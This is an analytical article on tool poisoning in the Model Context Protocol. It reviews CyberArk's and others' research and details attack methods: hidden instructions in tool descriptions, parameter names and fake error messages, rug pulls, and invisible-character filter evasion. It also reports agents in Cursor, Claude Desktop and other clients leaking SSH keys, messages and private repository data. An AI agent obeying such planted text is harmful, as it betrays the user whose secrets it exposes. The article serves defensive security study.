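# CyberArk Labs' research on tool poisoning in the Model Context Protocol

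## How MCP tools reach a model, and what Invariant Labs showed in April 2025

Tool poisoning is an attack on AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling other software. An attacker writes instructions into text that a tool supplies to the model, and the model may follow them as though its user had given them. On 30 May 2025, Simcha Kosman of CyberArk Labs, a security company's research group, argued in *Poison everywhere* that researchers had been looking for such instructions in too few places. Kosman claimed that every part of a tool's definition can carry the attack, and so can anything the tool returns. If so, a reviewer who reads only a tool's description could approve a tool that steals a private key.

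The attack works through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 so that AI applications could find and call outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, runs them on request and returns the results. An MCP client is the part of an AI application, such as the code editor Cursor, that fetches the tool definitions, passes them to the model and forwards the model's calls. According to Kosman, before MCP, a developer who wanted a model to use a tool wrote the tool's description into the prompt by hand, extracted the request from the model's reply, ran the function and sent the result back. MCP automates these steps, which means that the description now often comes from an unknown third party.

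### One call, from tool list to answer

Suppose a server offers a single harmless tool, a function called "add" that takes two integers. A developer might write it with the *MCP Python SDK*, the protocol's official toolkit, labeling the inputs a and b as integers and adding a one-line comment, "Add two numbers." The SDK uses the function's name, the input labels and the comment to generate the tool schema, the structured definition that the server will send out.

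The client first sends a tools/list message to request the server's tools. The server replies with the schema, which contains the name "add", the description, and an input section that lists a and b, gives their type and marks both as required. An application with several servers sends the request to each and merges the replies into one registry available to the model, according to the architecture overview from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project.

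When the user asks for the sum of 2 and 3, the client sends the question to the model together with the name, description and input section of every available tool. What the model receives depends on the provider. According to *Define tools*, Anthropic's interface builds a system prompt that contains both the tool definitions and the application developer's own instructions. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation.

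The model cannot run anything itself, so it produces a structured request, such as add(2, 3), which the client forwards to the server in a tools/call message. The server runs the function and returns "5" as text. In the sample client of the official Model Context Protocol tutorial, the client appends that text to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model, with the tool definitions attached again. This repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool, or until ten rounds have passed. If a tool fails, it returns an error message and a flag, and the client passes both to the model so that it can read the message and try something else.

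Text written by the server therefore enters the model's context (all the input the model receives when it produces its next words) at two points. The schema enters before the call, and in the tutorial's client it is present on every turn, whether or not the model uses the tool. The tool's output enters after the call.

The protocol's designers had foreseen some of the danger. In the first specification, issued in November 2024, the Model Context Protocol (2024) project advised that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, and that clients should show users a tool's inputs before sending them and check results before passing them to the model. These were recommendations ("should"), not requirements ("must"). The specification did require servers to clean their own outputs, but that gives little protection when the attacker controls the server. The revision in force in April 2025,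 Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025), repeated the advice and set one requirement for clients, which was to distrust annotations (a tool's optional hints about its own behaviour) unless they trust the server. The page set no such requirement for names, descriptions or input sections.

### Why a model may obey text it was meant only to read

Security researchers call the general problem indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads while working, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and found that web page text invisible to human readers could steer the Bing chatbot in Microsoft's browser when it read the page. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a more everyday example in *Prompt injection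 is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application.

Engineers solved a similar problem in older software by sending a database its commands and data separately, so that nothing a visitor types into a web form runs as a command. David C argues that language models offer no equivalent way to separate the two. A model takes in one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token from all the previous ones. That sequence includes the user's request, the tool definitions and the tool's output.

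Developers label the parts of a model's input and train models to give some labels more authority than others. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify the source of a passage largely by how it sounds, so a command phrased like a user's request can gain the user's authority even when it is labeled as tool output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) accordingly rates labels, separators and written warnings as useful but not a hard security boundary. Not every attack works, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injected instruction from the success of the attack, since a model can read the instruction and still carry on with the user's task.

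Tool descriptions are an especially difficult case because even honest ones contain instructions. Anthropic advises developers to write at least three or four sentences for each tool, explaining when the model should and should not use it. Models need to follow this guidance to use their tools well, and attackers exploit that by putting their own instructions in a description.

### Invariant Labs' two experiments

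On 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs, which builds security software for agents, published *MCP Security Notification*. In it, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer showed that an MCP server could hide instructions in a tool's description, which they called a tool poisoning attack (TPA). The attack depended on the model receiving the whole description while users typically saw a shortened version or none.

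Their first experiment used a calculator like the one above, with two changes. The function took a third input, a piece of text called "sidenote", and the description's honest first line was followed by a block marked as important. The block told the model to read two files before using the tool and copy their contents into the sidenote, with the false warning that the tool would otherwise fail. One file was Cursor's list of MCP servers, which often contains passwords for other services. The other was the user's private SSH key, which can let anyone who has it log in to the user's other machines. Further lines told the model to explain the mathematics of addition at length and not to mention the files.

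When Beurer-Kellner and Fischer ran the tool in Cursor, the agent read the files and sent them in the sidenote input. A call's inputs go to the server, which the attacker controls, so the function needed no code to steal the files. It only added two numbers and ignored the sidenote, so inspecting its code would not have revealed the theft.

Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its confirmation window showed only a brief summary with the tool's name. Even the expanded view left out the full input, so the user could not see that it contained the key. The specification had recommended displaying tool inputs to prevent this kind of leak.

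The second experiment worked without any call to the malicious tool. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one with another bogus calculator. The calculator's description falsely claimed that the application would crash and lose its data unless every email went to a particular address, which belonged to the attacker, with the real recipient named in the body. The agent then sent email to the attacker even when the user had specified someone else. The redirection was visible only in the inputs of the email call. Invariant called this shadowing, since one server's description changes how the agent uses another server's tool. It works because the model reads all the definitions together, and nothing stops one tool's description from affecting how the model uses another.

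Beurer-Kellner and Fischer showed that Cursor, a popular MCP client, would leak a private key in ordinary use through a tool that returned correct sums. Both of their experiments were demonstrations, documented with screenshots. They did not report success rates or the number of attempts, or name the model that Cursor was running. They also listed Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation company Zapier among those susceptible, but they ran both tests in Cursor and based this wider claim on the shared design of MCP clients.

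### Rug pulls and the proposed remedies

Invariant Labs pointed out that reading a tool's full description before accepting it protects a user only against the description as it stood that day. In a rug pull, the server offers a harmless definition, waits for approval and then replaces it with a malicious one. The protocol makes this easy because servers may legitimately change their tools at any time and notify the client, which then requests the new list. The specification's diagram of that exchange shows no step where the client goes back to the user. Python programmers already knew the pattern from public code libraries, where an attacker can upload a clean package and add harmful code in a later version.

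Invariant soon used a rug pull in a larger attack, which the programmer Simon Willison described in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (2025). The agent had access to the user's WhatsApp account through one server and to a "fact of the day" tool through another. The second server later replaced the tool's definition with one that redirected outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and attached the user's earlier messages. A long run of blank space pushed the stolen text out of view to the right. Cursor hid horizontal scrollbars by default, so the approval window appeared to contain only a short greeting.

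Beurer-Kellner and Fischer recommended three changes. Clients should display the full tool description and make clear which parts of it the model sees. They should pin the version of each server and its tools, and compare a checksum (a short fingerprint that changes when the text does) before running anything. They should also control what data can pass from one server to another. Invariant suggested its own product, among others, for this.

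Each change addresses a particular weakness but leaves some risk. Making a tool's description visible helps only if the user reads it and recognises the trick. Pinning stops a rug pull but doesn't catch a description that was malicious from the start. Barriers between servers are the most demanding of the three, because people connect several servers to one agent so that it can carry information between them.

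Willison supported showing descriptions and warning users of changes, but doubted that the fault lay in MCP. Any system that gives a model tools and exposes it to untrusted text has the same problem. Willison suggested that someone could attack the WhatsApp user without a malicious server, by sending them a message with instructions in it. The protocol's maintainers took a similar view in a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. They accepted that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's, and wrote that MCP adds to the problem by making a dangerous combination easy to assemble, because users routinely mix tools from several servers in one session.

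### "Line jumping"

The security firm Trail of Bits published its own account, *Jumping the line*, on 21 April 2025. The firm acknowledged that other researchers had called the weakness tool poisoning, and named it "line jumping" because the attack takes effect before anyone invokes a tool.

In Trail of Bits' example, which did a different kind of damage, a tool description falsely stated that the user's computer ran an obscure relative of Linux on which every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix was itself a command that let anyone on the machine read and alter the files in the user's home directory. The description also gave sample questions for which the model should apply the rule without calling the tool. Trail of Bits reported that the clients and models it tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction, which extended the evidence beyond Cursor.

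Trail of Bits also argued that this weakens the protocol's safeguards. MCP relies on users consenting to each tool call, but by then the harmful text is already in the context. MCP also keeps each server on a separate connection, but the model can still carry instructions from one server to another. The firm doubted that human review would help much, because many coding tools let users switch approvals off and people tend to ask an assistant for help with the commands they are least able to judge. Its advice, which overlapped with Invariant's, was to read tool descriptions before accepting them and to raise an alert whenever one changes.

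In all these demonstrations, the instructions were in the tool's description. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer wrote that protection should also cover the data passing to and from the model, but their two experiments did not test this. The schema that delivered the poisoned descriptions also contained parameter names, types and a list of required inputs, all supplied by the same server. The April experiments did not show whether a model would also follow instructions placed in those fields when the description was clean.

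## May 2025: CyberArk's tests of the whole tool schema

Two months after Invariant Labs' notification, Kosman put instructions into those other fields and observed how an agent responded. Kosman called this technique full-schema poisoning (FSP).

CyberArk sells identity security products that control which people and programs can use an organisation's accounts, passwords and keys. CyberArk says its Labs group studies attackers' methods to help defenders stop them. Palo Alto Networks (2026), a larger security company, announced on 11 February that it had completed its purchase of CyberArk. The price was $25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Idira launches as Palo Alto Networks extends CyberArk tech* (2026), and in May Palo Alto Networks launched Idira, which uses CyberArk's technology to manage the identities of people, machines and AI agents.

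CyberArk therefore had a commercial interest in publicising agents that leak private keys, which is a reason to read the post's broadest claims with care. But Kosman also published the attack code and reported a test that failed.

### Four fields in one client

Kosman altered from_function, the part of MCP's Python toolkit that generates tool schemas, to make the server send a schema with an instruction in a chosen field. A real attacker could do the same, since whoever runs a server decides what it sends. Kosman captured the network traffic with Wireshark to show the poisoned schema leaving the server, and then used the tool in Cursor. The first three tests targeted "sidenote", the spare input from Invariant's calculator.

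Kosman first put an instruction in the sidenote's type field, which normally holds one of a few fixed words, such as "integer" or "string". Cursor rejected the tool call because the schema was invalid, so the attack failed.

CyberArk next put an instruction in the list of required inputs, where any text can be a valid entry. This time the model tried to act on the instruction, but Cursor did not recognise the poisoned entry as one of the tool's inputs and refused the call. Kosman counted this as a partial success and suggested that other clients might let the call through, especially if the attacker poisoned one tool to influence the use of another.

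For the third test, Kosman put the instruction in an invented field called "extra", which is not part of the tool's function or its declared inputs. Cursor accepted the schema, the model followed the instruction and the tool ran. Kosman concluded that a model will process an undefined field if the structure around it is valid.

### A parameter name with no instruction in it

The last test needed no change to the toolkit. Kosman wrote an ordinary addition function with the description "Adds two numbers" and named its third input content_from_reading_ssh_id_rsa. The file id_rsa usually holds a user's private SSH key. Cursor ran the tool, and Kosman reported that the model had inferred what to do from the input's name alone.

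This is the hardest of the four attacks to catch automatically because the schema contains no instruction, so a scanner that looks for commands or threats finds nothing. Kosman's calculator relies on the fact that models routinely use an input's name to decide what to put in it. If a weather tool has an input called "city", for example, the model fills in a city without further guidance. A person who read the calculator's schema would probably notice the input's name, but an attacker could choose one that sounds more routine.

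Pearcy (2025) had described a similar attack before Kosman, on 15 May, in *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters* for HiddenLayer, another security company. Pearcy also used an addition tool, this time in Claude Desktop running Claude Sonnet 3.7, and gave it inputs with names such as "conversation_history" and "system_prompt". The model filled each input with the information its name described. When Pearcy used a longer name describing every previous output from every type of tool, the model also included results from other servers' tools.

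Pearcy checked whether the model was making things up. The system prompt it returned closely matched versions that other people had published, and its account of its reasoning resembled the reasoning that Claude displayed on request. Pearcy also warned that the client did not always give the same response, and that finding names that worked took perseverance. In a follow-up, *Beyond MCP*, HiddenLayer reported extracting system prompts and other sensitive information from Cursor and the Claude and ChatGPT desktop apps.

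Pearcy's inputs called for information already in the model's context, whereas Kosman's called for a private key, which the model first had to read from a file. Kosman's test therefore suggested that an input's name could prompt an agent to take an extra action, as well as to repeat information it already had.

### Delivery, obedience and the client's checks

A poisoned field does harm only if its text reaches the model, the model acts on it, and the client allows the resulting call. Kosman's verdicts of "fail", "partial" and "success" combine these steps, and separating them changes the interpretation of the tests.

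| Poisoned field | Text reached the model | Model acted on it | Cursor let the call through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Not shown | Not shown | No |
| Required list | Yes | Yes | No |
| Invented "extra" field | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parameter name | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Kosman wrote that the model processes every field in the schema. The network captures don't prove this, because they record what the server sent to Cursor, and a client could drop or rewrite fields before passing them to the model. The agent's behaviour is better evidence in three of the tests, where the model acted on text from the poisoned field, but the type test provides no such evidence.

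There is more direct evidence that some fields reach the model. *MCP*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes getting Claude Desktop to print the section of its system prompt that lists tools. That section contained titles, descriptions and parameter names. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that agent frameworks, the software libraries that connect models to tools, copy tool and input descriptions word for word into the model's context. Neither finding covers an invented field such as "extra".

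The evidence on obedience is weaker. Kosman tested a single client and did not name the model it was running, say how many times each attack ran or give a success rate. The results show that two of the attacks can work in Cursor, but not whether they work nearly every time or only occasionally. Pearcy's remark that responses vary makes this a practical concern.

Kosman summed up the tests under the heading "No field is safe", which goes further than the results. The type field was safe in Cursor. Kosman argued that a less strict client might be vulnerable, since the MCP specification does not require clients to check types as strictly as Cursor does. This is plausible, but Kosman did not test such a client or find out whether a model would obey an instruction in that field. Kosman also listed default values and the tool's name as fields at risk, but none of the four tests covered them.

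The failed test also shows why some fields are easier to protect than others. A client can reject a type outside a short list of legal values, and it can discard fields it does not recognise, as Kosman recommended. It can't restrict parameter names this way, because programmers need to be able to invent them. A more defensible version of the slogan would be that any field is dangerous if it can hold free text and the client passes it to the model.

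### Getting past a filter

Fourteen months later, Rashidi (2026) looked more closely at delivery in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*. The study ran eight attack techniques through a malicious server and a client that exchanged real MCP messages, both built by Rashidi. Two of the techniques used the input section of the schema.

One technique used a tool called verify_session, which had an innocent description. But the description of its only input contained an instruction to paste in the full conversation, including any API keys (the passwords that programs use), to verify the session. The other technique used a default value, one of the fields that Kosman had listed but not tested. The default settings of a tool for running software tests switched off its sandbox, the barrier that keeps a program away from the rest of the computer, so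 an agent that accepted them would lose that protection.

Rashidi then ran the text through a simple filter meant to resemble those that MCP clients use. It flagged only passages that contained both a commanding phrase, such as "must" or "before using", and a sensitive term, such as "id_rsa" or "password". Both schema attacks passed because they read like notes on how to configure a tool and contained none of the commanding phrases. Kosman's parameter name would also pass, since it includes "id_rsa" but no commanding phrase.

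A person who read the whole schema could still have spotted both attacks. Only one of the eight techniques got past both the filter and the human reviewer. It involved writing part of a tool's description in characters that screens do not display.

Rashidi reported that all eight techniques got text into the model's context, with the same results in three Python server libraries. This suggests that the protocol itself allows the delivery, rather than a quirk of one library. Rashidi counted text as reaching the context if it appeared in the messages that a typical agent copies into its prompt, but did not test whether any model would obey it, so the results don't show how often an attack would succeed.

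### Names and schema text in WebMCP

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, did measure what models do, but in WebMCP, a related system for browsers that lets a website offer tools to a visiting AI agent. In their experiments, an attacker's script running on the page changed the tools the agent could see. The researchers gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5-flash four tasks, including checking out a shopping cart and emailing a sales report. They counted an attack as successful when the agent called the malicious tool and sent data to the attacker.

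One of Lee and colleagues' comparisons appears to extend Kosman's last test from input names to tool names. A malicious tool with a neutral name and description never succeeded. One with a plausible business name succeeded in 39% of trials on average (55% with GPT-5.4, 50% with Claude and 12% with Gemini), and they attributed this to the name alone.

The paper's own account of the set-up casts doubt on that explanation. It says the plausible tool's description also warned about what would go wrong if the agent skipped the tool. For example, the description of a tool called report_formatter said that reports sent without formatting might display incorrectly. If the name and the description changed together, the 39% figure doesn't show how much the name contributed.

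Another experiment by Lee and colleagues is more useful because it varied the other fields while keeping the tool's name fixed as audit_logger. An instruction in the description alone succeeded every time with GPT-5.4 and Claude, and 80% of the time with Gemini. They then left the description neutral and added text to the input section encouraging the agent to include sensitive information. This succeeded every time with Gemini but never with GPT-5.4 or Claude, even in combination with the businesslike name.

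Adding the schema text to a poisoned description reduced the attack's success rate against Claude from 100% to zero. These results support Kosman's claim that text outside the description can control a model, but they suggest that the danger varies greatly between models and that the description is often the more effective place for an attack.

The exact percentages deserve less weight. Marking the malicious tool as read-only, with no other manipulation, succeeded 87% of the time in this experiment but only 6% of the time when Lee and colleagues tried a similar attack across all four tasks. The gap suggests that the task and the wording matter a great deal. They also used a software substitute for Chrome's built-in WebMCP, so results in an ordinary browser might differ.

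### The term enters the threat lists

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), a set of standard attacks that other researchers compiled for testing agents, includes an "out-of-scope parameter" attack that closely resembles Kosman's last test. A malicious tool requests an input that it does not need for its normal work, and the attack succeeds if the agent supplies it.

Two lists from March 2026 use Kosman's own term, full-schema poisoning. One of them, *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), cites CyberArk and gives full-schema poisoning its own entry among 38 threats. Its summary table limits the term to descriptions nested inside the input section, but the full entry follows Kosman in covering every field. The entry also gives poisoned types as a common example, without mentioning that Cursor had blocked the attack when Kosman tried it.

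Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) list full-schema poisoning among 57 threats in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*. They score its severity at 37 out of 50, which they class as high, and that of tool poisoning in general at 46.5. Each score is the sum of ratings for factors such as the damage an attack could do and how easily someone could repeat it. Their own experiments on seven clients assume that the attacker hides instructions in tool descriptions, so the score for full-schema poisoning is better read as a judgement about risk than as a measurement of how often the attack works.

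## CyberArk's attack through tool outputs, and the first objections

A tool can have a clean schema and still return harmful text when the model calls it. In the second half of the post, Kosman described two tools that do this and named the technique the advanced tool poisoning attack (ATPA). Both tools return a false error message with instructions to supply the user's private SSH key to get an answer.

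### The calculator

The first tool reuses Invariant's calculator, including the spare "sidenote" input, but its schema contains no instructions. In Kosman's account, the model calls the tool to add 2 and 3 and gets back a request to put the contents of the id_rsa file in the sidenote, with a suggestion to use a function called read_file. The model treats this as an ordinary problem to fix, reads the key with a file-reading tool from another server, and calls the calculator again with the key in the sidenote. The calculator then returns 5, so the user sees a correct answer.

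The code Kosman printed is narrower than this account. It returns the false error only if the sidenote already contains the word "addition"; otherwise it returns the sum. The schema doesn't explain what the sidenote is for, so the attack starts only if the model happens to use that word. A model might well write "simple addition" there, but Kosman did not report how often this happens.

The function also does nothing with the key it receives. If the attacker runs the server on their own machine, the call has already delivered the key. If the user runs the server locally, the attacker needs more code to send the key on, and a malicious program on the user's computer could often read the file without using a model. The attack makes more sense for a remote server, whose operator can reach the user's files only through the model.

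### The weather tool

In the second scenario, the tool is harmless. It takes a date as text, sends it to an online weather service as part of a web address, and returns whatever the service sends back. The attacker controls the service and uses an error message to tell the model to add the key after the date. When the model retries, the tool sends the date and the key to the service in the next web request, and the service replies with a temperature.

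| Input | Reply from Kosman's code |
|---|---|
| Calculator, sidenote containing "addition" | False error asking for the key |
| Calculator, any other sidenote | The sum |
| Weather service, a date alone | False error asking for the key |
| Weather service, a date followed by other text | 75°F |

Kosman warned that such a service could behave well while developers test it and make its demand only in production. According to its caption, the code works this way, but it contains no such condition. It returns the false error for every plain date, so a developer who tried the tool once would see the error.

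An attacker could easily add the missing condition, since the operator of a remote service can vary its replies by time, traffic or customer. The rug pull in Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) had a working delayed trigger that activated on the server's second launch. Kosman's warning is therefore plausible, although the printed code does not demonstrate it.

Reviewing the schema misses both attacks because the false error isn't in the schema. Reading the calculator's source code would reveal the demand, but reading the weather tool's code would not, because the text exists only on the attacker's machine. Pinning the tool's version doesn't help either, since the tool never changes.

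A careful reviewer might still notice that the weather tool passes on any text it receives. A version that accepted only a number from the service would have blocked the false error. Many useful tools can't be this strict, because people want them to return web pages, emails or documents.

### What the attack needs

Neither the calculator nor the weather tool opens files, so the agent needs another tool that can read the key, and permission to use it. According to Embrace The Red, Claude Desktop asked the user before each call to an outside tool, while GitHub Copilot offered an "Always Allow" option. A user who had chosen that option for the file reader would not see a request to read the key.

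The malicious tool also needs an input that can carry the key out. The calculator's two integers can't hold it, but the sidenote can. The weather tool's date also works because the schema defines it only as text. If the tool had accepted only dates, the retry would not have sent the key out.

Finally, the second call has to go through without anyone noticing what it contains. If the client displays the full input, the user can see the key and refuse. Kosman argued that nobody can examine every call in production, where agents may make thousands a minute, but did not describe what the user saw or approved in these two tests.

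The attack also works only if the model complies. Kosman's evidence that it does is limited to one screenshot for each scenario, with no model name or success rate, as in the schema tests. In later tests reported in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, false errors succeeded 39% of the time on average, with rates from 1% to 85% depending on the model.

### How new was it?

ATPA is a form of indirect prompt injection, which Greshake and colleagues had described two years before Kosman called ATPA "a novel attack class". *MCPTox* (2025), a set of tests for poisoned tool descriptions, points out that the earlier agent benchmarks it reviewed all placed their attacks in tool outputs. Attacks through tool descriptions were newer, so "advanced" is an odd name for an attack through outputs.

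Greshake and colleagues had even used a false error message. They built a test assistant on GPT-4 with simulated tools and planted a fake emergency notice in a Wikipedia article about Albert Einstein. When a user asked where Einstein was born, the search tool returned the article. The model followed the notice's instruction to search for a code word, supposedly to fix the problem. That search returned a second planted instruction, to talk like a pirate, which the model also followed.

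They also warned that tools meant only for reading can send data out, because a request for a web page can carry information to whoever runs the site. Kosman's weather tool leaks the key this way.

Other researchers had already attacked MCP agents through tool outputs. In *MCP Safety Audit* (April 2025), Radosevich and Halloran planted commands in a file about MCP, which a user then added to a searchable database. The user told Claude to look up MCP in the database and run the results. Claude found the user's API keys and posted them to a company-wide Slack channel. This attack was easier than Kosman's because the user had asked Claude to act on whatever it found.

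The same month, Invariant Labs tried a version of its WhatsApp attack that needs no malicious server. The attacker only sent the user a message, which reached the agent when it used a trusted tool to list recent chats. Cursor's agent then leaked the user's contacts.

The wording that had worked in a tool description failed at first in a tool output, so Invariant had to disguise the start of the message as the end of a chat record. It found outputs slightly harder to exploit than descriptions, and suggested that one reason might be that developers train models to give tool outputs less authority.

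The most recent precedent was Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), published on 26 May, four days before Kosman's post. Programmers store code on GitHub in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner filed one complaining that the project's author deserved more recognition and asking for information from the author's other repositories.

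The user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. Claude read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories, and put it in a proposed change to the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leak included the user's salary and plans to move to South America. The agent used GitHub's official MCP server, and Invariant Labs stressed that the attack works even when every tool is trustworthy. GitHub could not fix the problem in its server's code, because the server had no bug.

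Kosman's attack differs from these in how it persuades the model and how it extracts the data. Agents routinely correct their input and retry after an error, so when the tool the user wanted returns a false error, the model can treat reading the key as part of the user's task. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later reported that an agent may try to "fix" a failing tool with information from its context, and that attackers can exploit this.

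Kosman also didn't need a separate tool to send messages or publish files. The failing tool's own input carries the key out, and the correct answer that follows gives the user no reason to be suspicious. These are useful additions to indirect prompt injection, but not a new class of attack.

### The objections on Hacker News

On 8 June 2025, readers of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, debated Kosman's post. Willison liked the parameter name example because the tool would look safe in a client that showed only its description. But Willison thought the post added little to the known problem that any MCP tool a user installs could do terrible things, especially alongside a tool that reads files. Willison advised users to be careful what they install.

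A reader called charleyc replied that this advice doesn't cover the weather case. In that case the user has installed a legitimate tool, and the malicious text comes from the service behind it, so even a request to a trusted website could become an attack. In Kosman's example the attacker runs the service from the start, but the tool would behave the same way if someone broke into a legitimate service. The reply answers Willison's advice well, but it doesn't show that the attack is new.

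Another reader, calrain, accused Kosman of fearmongering and compared the danger to that of any third-party code. Calrain argued that companies that control their own MCP servers and check their suppliers would not have this problem. In reply, akoboldfrying wrote that people can audit code on their own machine and decide when to update it, but can't do either with code on someone else's. Another reader, spoaceman7777, pointed out that web browsers deal with untrusted servers all the time. However, browsers have fixed rules about which parts of a page can run as code, and language models have no equivalent rules.

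The reader akoboldfrying also thought Kosman's proposed defences did not go nearly far enough. akoboldfrying argued that if a model reads a tool's output and can then call other tools, nobody can safely use a tool they don't completely control. Even a web search would be unsafe, since an attacker could raise the search ranking of a page that asks for the user's key. A reader called fwip objected that a disciplined user could review every proposed call and refuse the bad ones. That would work in principle but remove much of the reason for using an agent.

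### Would a sandbox be enough?

Two readers suggested simpler fixes. One, fitzn, noticed that all of Kosman's scenarios seemed to rely on a tool that reads the local disk, and advised against installing such a tool outside a sandbox. The other, meander_water, wrote that running the MCP server in a sandbox would "trivially" prevent the attack.

Removing the file reader stops both of Kosman's ATPA scenarios, provided the agent has no other way to open the key, such as a tool that runs commands. Putting the file reader in a sandbox that contains only the user's project also works, because the key is out of reach. With either measure, an attacker could still steal anything else the agent can read. In Invariant's GitHub attack, for example, the private information came from an online account, so the agent did not need a local file reader.

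Sandboxing only the malicious tool does much less. The calculator and the weather tool never open the key file, so denying them access to the disk changes nothing. Another reader, tuananh, described a sandbox that also blocks network access unless the user allows it. This would prevent a calculator running on the user's computer from sending the key elsewhere. But the weather tool needs the network to work, and it sends the key to the same service that the user has allowed it to contact.

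Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* offers a more general way to judge these fixes with its "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. Removing the file reader takes away one source of private data, but an agent connected to someone's email or private code still has plenty to leak.

### CyberArk's list of 13 threats

CyberArk returned to the subject on 16 June 2025, when its researcher Nil Ashkenazi published *Is your AI safe?*, an analysis of 13 threats to MCP users. One of them, "composability chaining", closely resembles the weather scenario. It is named after MCP's composability feature, which lets one server act as a client of another. The user connects to a server that looks trustworthy but secretly passes requests to a second server. The second server returns a genuine weather report with an added instruction to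 call another tool and include the computer's environment variables, settings in which developers often store passwords and API keys.

The attacker's text again comes from a remote machine that the user never chose to trust. Unlike Kosman's service, the hidden server returns the right answer immediately, without a false error. The attacker also sets up both servers, so a reviewer who read the first server's code could find the connection to the second. Ashkenazi described this attack as a scenario and did not report testing it.

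Another threat on Ashkenazi's list helps explain how a user might approve Kosman's retry. A malicious server triggers five to ten harmless permission requests, until the user is clicking "Allow" out of habit, and then makes a dangerous one that the user may approve without reading.

Several of the other threats depend little on a model obeying hidden text. In some, the attacker already has access to the victim's computer and uses badly protected MCP servers to read restricted files or steal stored credentials. Ashkenazi argued that poor security practices, particularly in managing identities, often make such attacks possible, and that MCP-specific defences do not replace authentication, access control and proper secrets management.

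CyberArk sells products for these purposes, but the advice also applies to Kosman's two scenarios. If the agent runs under an account that cannot read the private key, a false error cannot make it hand the key over. Access control offers less protection when the attacker wants data that the agent needs for its work, as with the private repositories in Invariant's GitHub attack.

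## How the protocol, software makers and later tests answered, June 2025 to November 2026

Kosman ended *Poison everywhere* with four recommendations. Security tools should scan a tool's source code and every field of its schema for passages written as instructions to a model. Clients should accept only known fields and parameters, and reject or flag anything else. Companies should monitor running agents for tools that ask for sensitive data and for models that make unexpected calls right after an error. Developers should train or prompt models to treat unusual requirements as suspicious, such as a calculator that needs a private key.

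Client makers can do much of this without changing the protocol. But Kosman also called for research into safer standards for connecting models to tools, and MCP's maintainers have released three new versions of the specification since the post appeared.

### What changed in the specification

The new versions of the protocol date from June 2025, November 2025 and July 2026. Their official lists of changes don't mention CyberArk or tool poisoning, so there is no sign that Kosman's post prompted any of them.

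The June version of the Model Context Protocol introduced structured output, according to its list of changes. A tool can now declare the format of its results, for example that a temperature must be a number. The server must then follow that format, and clients should check that it does. An honest developer could use this to keep the false error out of Kosman's weather tool.

Structured output is optional, though, and whoever runs the server defines the format, so a malicious server can declare a field that holds any text. The protocol's tools page also advises servers to repeat structured results as ordinary text for older clients, and its sample error message is plain text with no declared format.

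In November 2025, the maintainers changed how the protocol handles errors. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), when a tool rejects an input, such as a date in the wrong format, the error should now be returned in the tool's result so that the model can correct itself. The new tools page recommends that clients pass these errors to the model, and gives the example of a message rejecting a departure date because it is not in the future.

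This makes agents more useful, since a model that can't read an error can't fix its mistake. It also turns the behaviour that Kosman's false errors exploit into official advice. The same page still advises clients to check results before passing them to the model, but gives no method for distinguishing a genuine error from a demand for a key.

The November version also recommended that tool names have at most 128 characters and use only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. These limits make it harder to hide a paragraph of instructions in a name. But they don't apply to parameter names, and Kosman's parameter name content_from_reading_ssh_id_rsa would have satisfied them anyway.

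The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol made Kosman's advice to reject unexpected fields harder to follow. According to its list of changes, a tool's input and output sections may now use any keyword from JSON Schema 2020-12, a general standard for describing data. These include keywords for comments and examples, which can hold free text. A strict client would have to allow these fields or refuse some legitimate tools.

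Yet the maintainers can require clients to reject a bad definition, as they did in the July version. It added an optional field that copies one of a tool's inputs into the header of a web request. The protocol's rules for remote connections require a client to drop a tool if its entry in this field is badly formatted. The maintainers set no comparable rule for instructions hidden in descriptions or parameter names.

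### Changed tools and the missing second approval

All three versions keep the rule that clients must distrust a tool's annotations (hints about its behavior) unless they trust the server. None of them includes an instruction for clients to ask the user for approval again when a server changes its tools.

The July version forbids servers from varying their list of tools between connections or as a side effect of other requests. In principle, this rules out some triggers for a rug pull. However, the maintainers introduced the ban while removing sessions from the protocol, and a malicious server can ignore it.

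Developers have proposed stronger measures. One would let clients pin a tool's definition by checksum, as Invariant Labs had recommended. Another would standardise interceptors, programs that inspect or alter the messages between client and server. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004*, a design note for software that monitors MCP traffic, records that neither had entered the specification by 1 May 2026, and neither appears in the July list of changes. The Model Context Protocol project's security group nevertheless describes interceptors as the main place to enforce security decisions while an agent runs, which is close to Kosman's advice on monitoring.

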